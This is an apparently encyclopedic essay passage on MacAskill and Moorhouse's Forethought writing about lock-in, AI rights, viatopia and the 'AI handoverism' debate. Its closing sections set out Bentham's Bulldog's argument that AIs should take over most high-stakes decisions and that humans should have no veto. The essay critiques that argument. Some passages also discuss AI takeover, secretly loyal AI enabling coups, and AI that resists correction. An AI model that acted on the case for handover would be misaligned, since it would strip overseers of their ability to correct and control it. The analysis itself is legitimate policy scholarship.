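The result depends on how much more weight harms get than goods. MacAskill's draft estimate is that, given moral uncertainty, they should get about four to ten times as much. At ten times, executed threats that used 1% of resources would leave the future at 89% of its potential, and they would have to use about 9% to make its value negative. So on his figures, a small number of executed threats would do serious damage but would not ruin the future.

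Digital beings would make convenient hostages, because anyone with enough hardware could create and torment them. Paying owners to treat them well could also encourage extortion, since an owner who learns that a minority will pay to end suffering has a reason to create more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that a legal ban could reliably separate such schemes from honest trade. They admit that they have not studied threats in depth, and note that people hesitate to publish on the subject because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

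MacAskill revised his estimate of Flourishing, the expected value of the future if people survive, in response to these arguments. In *What We Owe the Future* he had put it below 1% of its potential. He raised it to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on 5–10% after examining them more closely. The change makes survival more valuable. With an 80% chance of survival, perfecting the future would gain about 400 times as much as ending all risk to survival if Flourishing is 1%, but only 36 to 76 times as much if it is 5–10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay adds "a big caveat", which is that the estimate sets aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Executed threats could cause such suffering, so the estimate leaves out much of what could make bargaining disastrous.

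### Why time might not correct the mistakes

A bad settlement might not matter much if later generations could undo it. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) answers a common objection to planning for the distant future, which is that the effects of present actions "wash out" and only extinction is permanent.

He first disputes that extinction is so special. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, the region would stay empty only a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than it first seems, provided the replacement civilisations were as good as humanity's. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation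 too, so anyone who opposes takeover for its long-run effects is already judging which civilisation would be better.

MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have been different, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change its value. He calls strong cases lock-in. A locked-in society can still change. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner's government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still narrow the range of possible futures.

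History offers few clear examples of such permanence, partly because rulers die, their successors disagree with them and institutions drift. MacAskill thinks AGI could remove each of these obstacles. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, give that AGI control over every military and police robot, and store copies of it in many places. If later versions drifted, officials could reload the original to check them, as if Americans could ask James Madison to interpret the US Constitution. Rival countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems would do.

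Rulers might also live indefinitely, or copy themselves. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. People who expected to live indefinitely would have a selfish reason to entrench their power as well as an ideological one. People might also edit their own minds to fix their beliefs. A zealot could choose never to doubt a religion again, and social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same.

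Most new minds will probably be digital, and their makers will choose what those minds want. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who had been designed to be loyal. Even without a dictator, each generation could build its moral views into the next, which could stop moral progress if it depends partly on young people who don't share their parents' assumptions. The people who decide how to treat digital beings could also design them to approve of that treatment.

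Outside pressure might also fade. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and new technology would no longer upset the existing order once people had invented nearly everything. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever claims them first could keep them. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies within reach, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output, so the first claims could come soon after an intelligence explosion.

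Permanence can be achieved in stages. A government secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, his summary of the essay, he estimated a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion would begin within ten years.

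MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He offers no calculation for this judgement, but a simple case shows how strong it is. Suppose the future will be either worthless or ideal, with a 50% chance of each. To remove a third of the variance, this century's events would have to move the chance of an ideal future to about 79% or about 21%.

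### Whether anyone can steer what lasts

An earlier critique, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, faults MacAskill's 2022 book for conflating an immortal power that takes over and forbids change with decentralised competition that settles on whichever values are fittest. The distinction matters because nobody chooses the outcome of the competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the rise of agriculture as a past example and names three conditions that could stop such competition: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong advantage for defenders. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that competition could prevent people from choosing their future. But MacAskill also fears that a world government or strong defences could make a bad choice permanent.

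Moorhouse is more cautious about how long the effects of present actions could last. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, he said he was not confident they could last millions of years, but found it plausible enough to influence priorities. He added that most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes.

Even if this century's events will shift the odds, it is harder to show that anyone can predict which way a given policy will shift them. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's launch post for the series, gave the example of rights for digital beings, which could end up disempowering humans. MacAskill agreed that any particular attempt to improve the future might not be reliably good.

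In the April 2026 thread, another reader argued that if both convergence and trade will probably fall short, people should make steady improvements instead of aiming for a near-best future. Moorhouse hoped the two approaches would mostly lead to the same actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome. This could happen with digital beings if a welfare code improved their treatment but confirmed their status as property.

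## August 2025 to late 2026: proposals for keeping moral questions open

People who suspect that some of their moral views are wrong, but can't tell which, have reason to put off decisions that would be hard to undo. In "How to Make the Future Better", the last main essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists ways to delay such decisions and ways to improve the ones that can't wait. He writes that the case for his whole approach "stands or falls" with concrete actions like these. He warns that he has not vetted these actions deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

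### Buying time

MacAskill's first aim is to prevent autocracy, which could force civilisation onto a single path. He draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who describe three ways that AI could help a small group seize power. AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, they could have loyalties that nobody can detect, or a few people could have sole access to the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design. MacAskill's remedies include AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with coups, several suppliers of military AI, and security rules that apply even to a company's senior executives. He would also give ordinary citizens superintelligent advisers, because people may lose much of their bargaining power once nobody needs their labour.

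He would also postpone large claims on space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that harvested it first could dominate everyone else without fighting. A ban could take effect only when an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that new space laws include a clause allowing travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, since governments don't expect rapid expansion. But if governments accept a rule only because they don't yet care about it, a great power may break it when it wants to harvest most of the Sun's energy.

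Slowing the intelligence explosion would postpone many decisions at once. But if the United States slowed down, China could race ahead, and limits on software research would be hard to enforce. MacAskill has some hope that leaders would see a slowdown as in their own interest, because few of them would welcome an economy that doubled every six months. Spying would also make it hard for either country to speed up in secret.

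A country with a secure lead could keep humans involved in AI research and avoid pooling its companies' computers without losing that lead. Pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. But a secure lead could produce an autocracy, so MacAskill prefers that the lead belong to a coalition of democracies, a country that divides power among several companies, or a fully global project.

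In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggested speeding up software research now, so that there would be less room for sudden improvement later. This might make the explosion more gradual, but it is in tension with buying time, because people would have to be ready sooner.

### A law that expires

For decisions that can't wait, MacAskill proposes explicitly temporary commitments. Major new laws and institutions would lapse unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Its members started negotiating permanent agreements after five years, and these came into force four years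 later. MacAskill thinks temporary commitments suit the question of AI rights especially well, because nobody yet knows enough to answer it.

The following example is not one of his proposals. Suppose a country passes a law on digital beings that forbids developers to train AI systems to deny having feelings, requires owners to shut a system down permanently if it asks, and gives no AI system a vote. The law expires after 20 years unless the legislature renews it.

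Twenty years may be far too long. If AI produces a century of technological progress each decade, the law will stay in force through two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Suppose this one expires once the country's AI systems have done 1,000 times as much computation as they did in the law's first year. It will last about eight years if computation grows 2.5-fold a year and about four if it grows tenfold, so faster change brings an earlier review.

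The drafters must also decide what happens if the legislature can't agree. If the law lapses, digital beings lose all their protection, and an industry that dislikes the law only has to block its renewal. If the old rules continue until a new law replaces them, the beings are safer, but the legislature has less reason to reconsider them. MacAskill mentions that interest groups might also spend enormous sums fighting for influence whenever a renewal is due.

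Expiry dates also work better for protections than for political rights. If a law gave digital beings the vote, they might outnumber human voters by the time it came up for renewal, and could then renew it themselves. Without the vote, they would have no say in whether a law was renewed, and their makers might by then have trained them to approve of whatever it allowed.

Several US states have moved to ban legal status for AI. In the *AI Frontiers* article "It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood", Heather Alexander urges them to keep their options open. An expiry clause would at least force those states to review their bans.

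### What MacAskill and Moorhouse propose on AI rights

Most of what MacAskill recommended in August 2025 is preparation, and neither he nor Forethought has drawn up a list of rights for governments to adopt. He wants other AI companies to follow Anthropic in hiring staff to work on AI welfare. He wants governments and companies to affirm the importance of digital welfare in their policy statements, even if only vaguely at first. He also wants people to start discussing economic and political rights, since the debate so far has focused on consciousness and welfare.

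In the March 2025 paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for giving digital beings "negative" rights, which require others not to interfere, such as rights to hold property and make contracts. They also consider a right to leave one's circumstances permanently, which humans don't need but a digital being might, because anyone with a saved copy could restart it. Under this right, owners could not reload a copy that had objected to being reloaded.

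MacAskill and Moorhouse would also set minimum standards for the minds that developers may create. A sentient digital mind would have to be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its situation. Governments might ban some designs, such as simulations of living people who have not consented. They think such rules should arguably not depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, because they don't expect people to agree.

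The accuracy requirement would probably be the hardest to enforce. An inspector can test whether a system can refuse a task, but testing whether it reports its interests accurately requires some other way of finding out what those interests are. The standards also apply only to sentient minds, so regulators who can't agree on which systems are sentient would still need a rule about which ones to cover.

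MacAskill and Moorhouse think some AI rights would make it easier for AI to take over, so they do not favour granting as many as possible. They think the priority for now is research into which rights would be desirable, and under what conditions. In "How to Make the Future Better", MacAskill adds that rights to good treatment and to wages could slow the intelligence explosion by making AI labour more expensive. But a country that granted these rights on its own would fall behind its rivals. He thinks they would need an international agreement, which would be very hard to verify.

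### Viatopia

Delay helps only if people use the time well. MacAskill calls a society that is able to do so a viatopia. His January 2026 essay for Forethought, *Viatopia*, defines it as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, adventurers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they can tell that they should climb to higher ground and look around.

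The conditions he suggests are provisional. Some would help a society whatever its aims. These include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Others would help it choose its aims well. People would keep many possible futures open, reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win over time. Their institutions would help them achieve what they value, and would be stable and hard to overturn.

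MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which starts from a picture of the ideal society. Past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, often look dystopian to later readers, and he expects that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to wiser descendants. The "long reflection", an idea he and Ord have promoted, is closer to viatopia. It is a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what the best society would be. MacAskill now treats it as one candidate for viatopia. Another is a "grand bargain" that divides the universe's resources among people with different values.

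He also rejects what Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", which means simply solving the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks this approach gives no guidance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. But his own list doesn't settle that choice either, because wealth and technology favour speed, low risk and open options favour delay, and he has not said how to weigh them.

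The condition of stability raises another difficulty, because institutions that nobody can easily overturn would protect their founders' mistakes as well as open debate. If the founders left digital beings out of the debate, later reformers might find it very hard to include them. MacAskill promised further essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice, and the proposal's value depends largely on whether they resolve such conflicts.

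### AI that helps people reflect

People in a viatopia would probably do much of their thinking with AI's help, so the AI's character matters. MacAskill distinguishes three main approaches to safety. A value-aligned AI wants to do good, a corrigible AI lets people correct it, and a controlled AI can't do harm even if it tries. He supports all three, but he thinks people who care about how good the future is, and not only about survival, have extra reason to work on value alignment. An AI adviser of good character could push back when a president proposed something selfish, as a decent human adviser would.

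Giving an AI good values might also limit the damage if it took over. An AI that cared somewhat about humanity might leave people a flourishing Earth while it used the resources of other star systems. MacAskill admits that this argument has limited force, because developers who failed badly enough to lose control of an AI would probably also have failed to give it good values.

MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about ethics and to want whatever is in fact best. An AI that reasons about ethics in a slightly wrong way might correct itself, while one with slightly wrong values would more likely try to preserve them. But an AI that follows its own moral reasoning may be harder for people to correct, and he acknowledges that this conflict could be serious. In 2025 he doubted that companies would build such AI, because they want models that make predictable judgements and avoid controversy.

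Even a company that prefers predictable AI has to decide what the AI should do when its instructions conflict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an AI that must obey both the US Constitution and the president. The company would have to decide how sure the AI must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before refusing it. Governments that knew this threshold, and could verify that the AI followed it, could better judge the threat posed by a rival's AI, which could make treaties easier to reach. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill also lists AI character and AI welfare among the neglected areas he wants effective altruists to work on.

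He would speed up the development of AI tools for checking facts, forecasting and advising governments, and have an independent agency rate AI models on how well they help users form accurate beliefs. He and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. The result is encouraging for questions with well-established answers, but it is weaker evidence about ethics, where nobody can look up the answer. A model this persuasive may also be able to convince people of false beliefs.

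MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to rely too little on AI advice than too much. He suggested that donors buy early access to the best models and pay to have them study large strategic and philosophical questions. He discussed paying for AI labour during an intelligence explosion again with his colleague Mia Taylor in Forethought's October 2026 podcast episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures*.

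### Who should do the reflecting

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would go further than taking advice from AI, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions itself. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, one of the people Hendrycks criticised. He wrote the article while a visiting scholar at Forethought, which published it in June as a personal guest post.

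The article compares three kinds of future. In an "optimal" future, decision-makers follow the right values; in a "compromise" future, they follow a compromise among reasonable values; and in an "unguided" future, they do neither, much as today. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise future has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided future has less than 10% of the value of a compromise, and so less than 1% of the value of an optimal future. The article predicts that well-made AI would probably bring about an optimal future if there are moral facts and a compromise future if there are none, while continued human control would probably leave the future unguided. This is more pessimistic about human control than MacAskill's estimate that the future will achieve 5–10% of its potential if people survive, especially since his figure also covers futures in which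 AI makes the decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing power to AIs. The AIs should be aligned, good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences and far more intelligent than people. They should also have proved themselves on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. The handover could be gradual, as AIs gain political rights and come to outnumber human voters. Humans might keep the Solar System, and a legal procedure like a constitutional convention might let them take power back.

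That procedure would offer weak protection, because once AIs held most of the votes and controlled the legal system, humans could take power back only if the AIs let them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that leaving humans in charge is risky too, since people have often kept harmful institutions for a very long time.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects a human veto, arguing that a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would not improve them. But in chess, anyone can check who is better by seeing who wins. The article suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks to find out whether AI is better than people at moral philosophy. Philosophers disagree about many of the answers, so they would largely be judging how convincing the AI's arguments sound.

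In August 2025 MacAskill favoured strategies that leave power with people of many moral outlooks, so that they can debate and trade with one another. He did not propose a handover, though he considered an argument for having one decision-maker. If the goods in a society multiply together, a single ruler who might get everything right could be worth more than many people who each get something wrong. He found this intriguing but, given the terrible record of centralised power, wanted more investigation before anyone acted on it. He also noted that anyone who would rather gamble on a superintelligence than trust human decisions couldn't carry out the plan, because other people would think it too risky and stop them.

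Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about philosophy and AI, worries that an AI that seems aligned could unintentionally corrupt people's values or lead them to false conclusions. The worry applies to AI advice as well as to handover. Dai would prefer to pause AI development and enhance human intelligence first. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another participant asked MacAskill whether he shared Dai's worry but thought a pause unrealistic, and so aimed to make AI better at philosophy; whether he rejected the worry and trusted people to trade once everyone had a fair share of resources; or whether he would leave the philosophical questions to AI entirely.

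MacAskill's essays come closest to the first position. He expects trade to leave the future well short of near-best, and he does not propose a full handover. He lists sophisticated arguments for false claims among the dangers of AI, yet he also wants AI to get better at reasoning about concepts sooner. Dai thinks that, without a pause, good strategic advice from AI might matter even more than good philosophy. Dai also asked what philosophical answers Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company, would give Musk. If each AI adviser gave answers that suited its owner, the owners would come no closer to agreement.

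By November 2026 the idea of handing the future over to AI had a name, "AI handoverism", and open opponents. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) objects that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and calls on humanists to take the lead. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says handoverism is mainstream among effective altruists. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had rejected handover a week earlier, but Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer otherwise from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements.

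Williams cites an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, and reports that the public strongly opposes it. The estimate depends on what counts as support. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an AI developer who did not want a benevolent AI to rule over people but saw no other option once superintelligence exists. Teslo herself objects that even the optimistic visions of life after AGI leave little room for people to determine their own future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies have no better plan, though they know people don't want a handover. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

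In reply to the concern about self-determination, Bentham's Bulldog argues that permanent human rule would itself exclude almost everyone, because digital minds could vastly outnumber humans. This is persuasive if those minds have interests, but if they have none, a handover would take self-government away from the only beings who can value it. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that even a small chance of digital sentience should carry great weight, because there could be so many digital minds. People with linear views use the same kind of reasoning when they favour a tiny chance of a near-best future over a guaranteed good one, and those who reject that gamble have reason to hesitate over this one.
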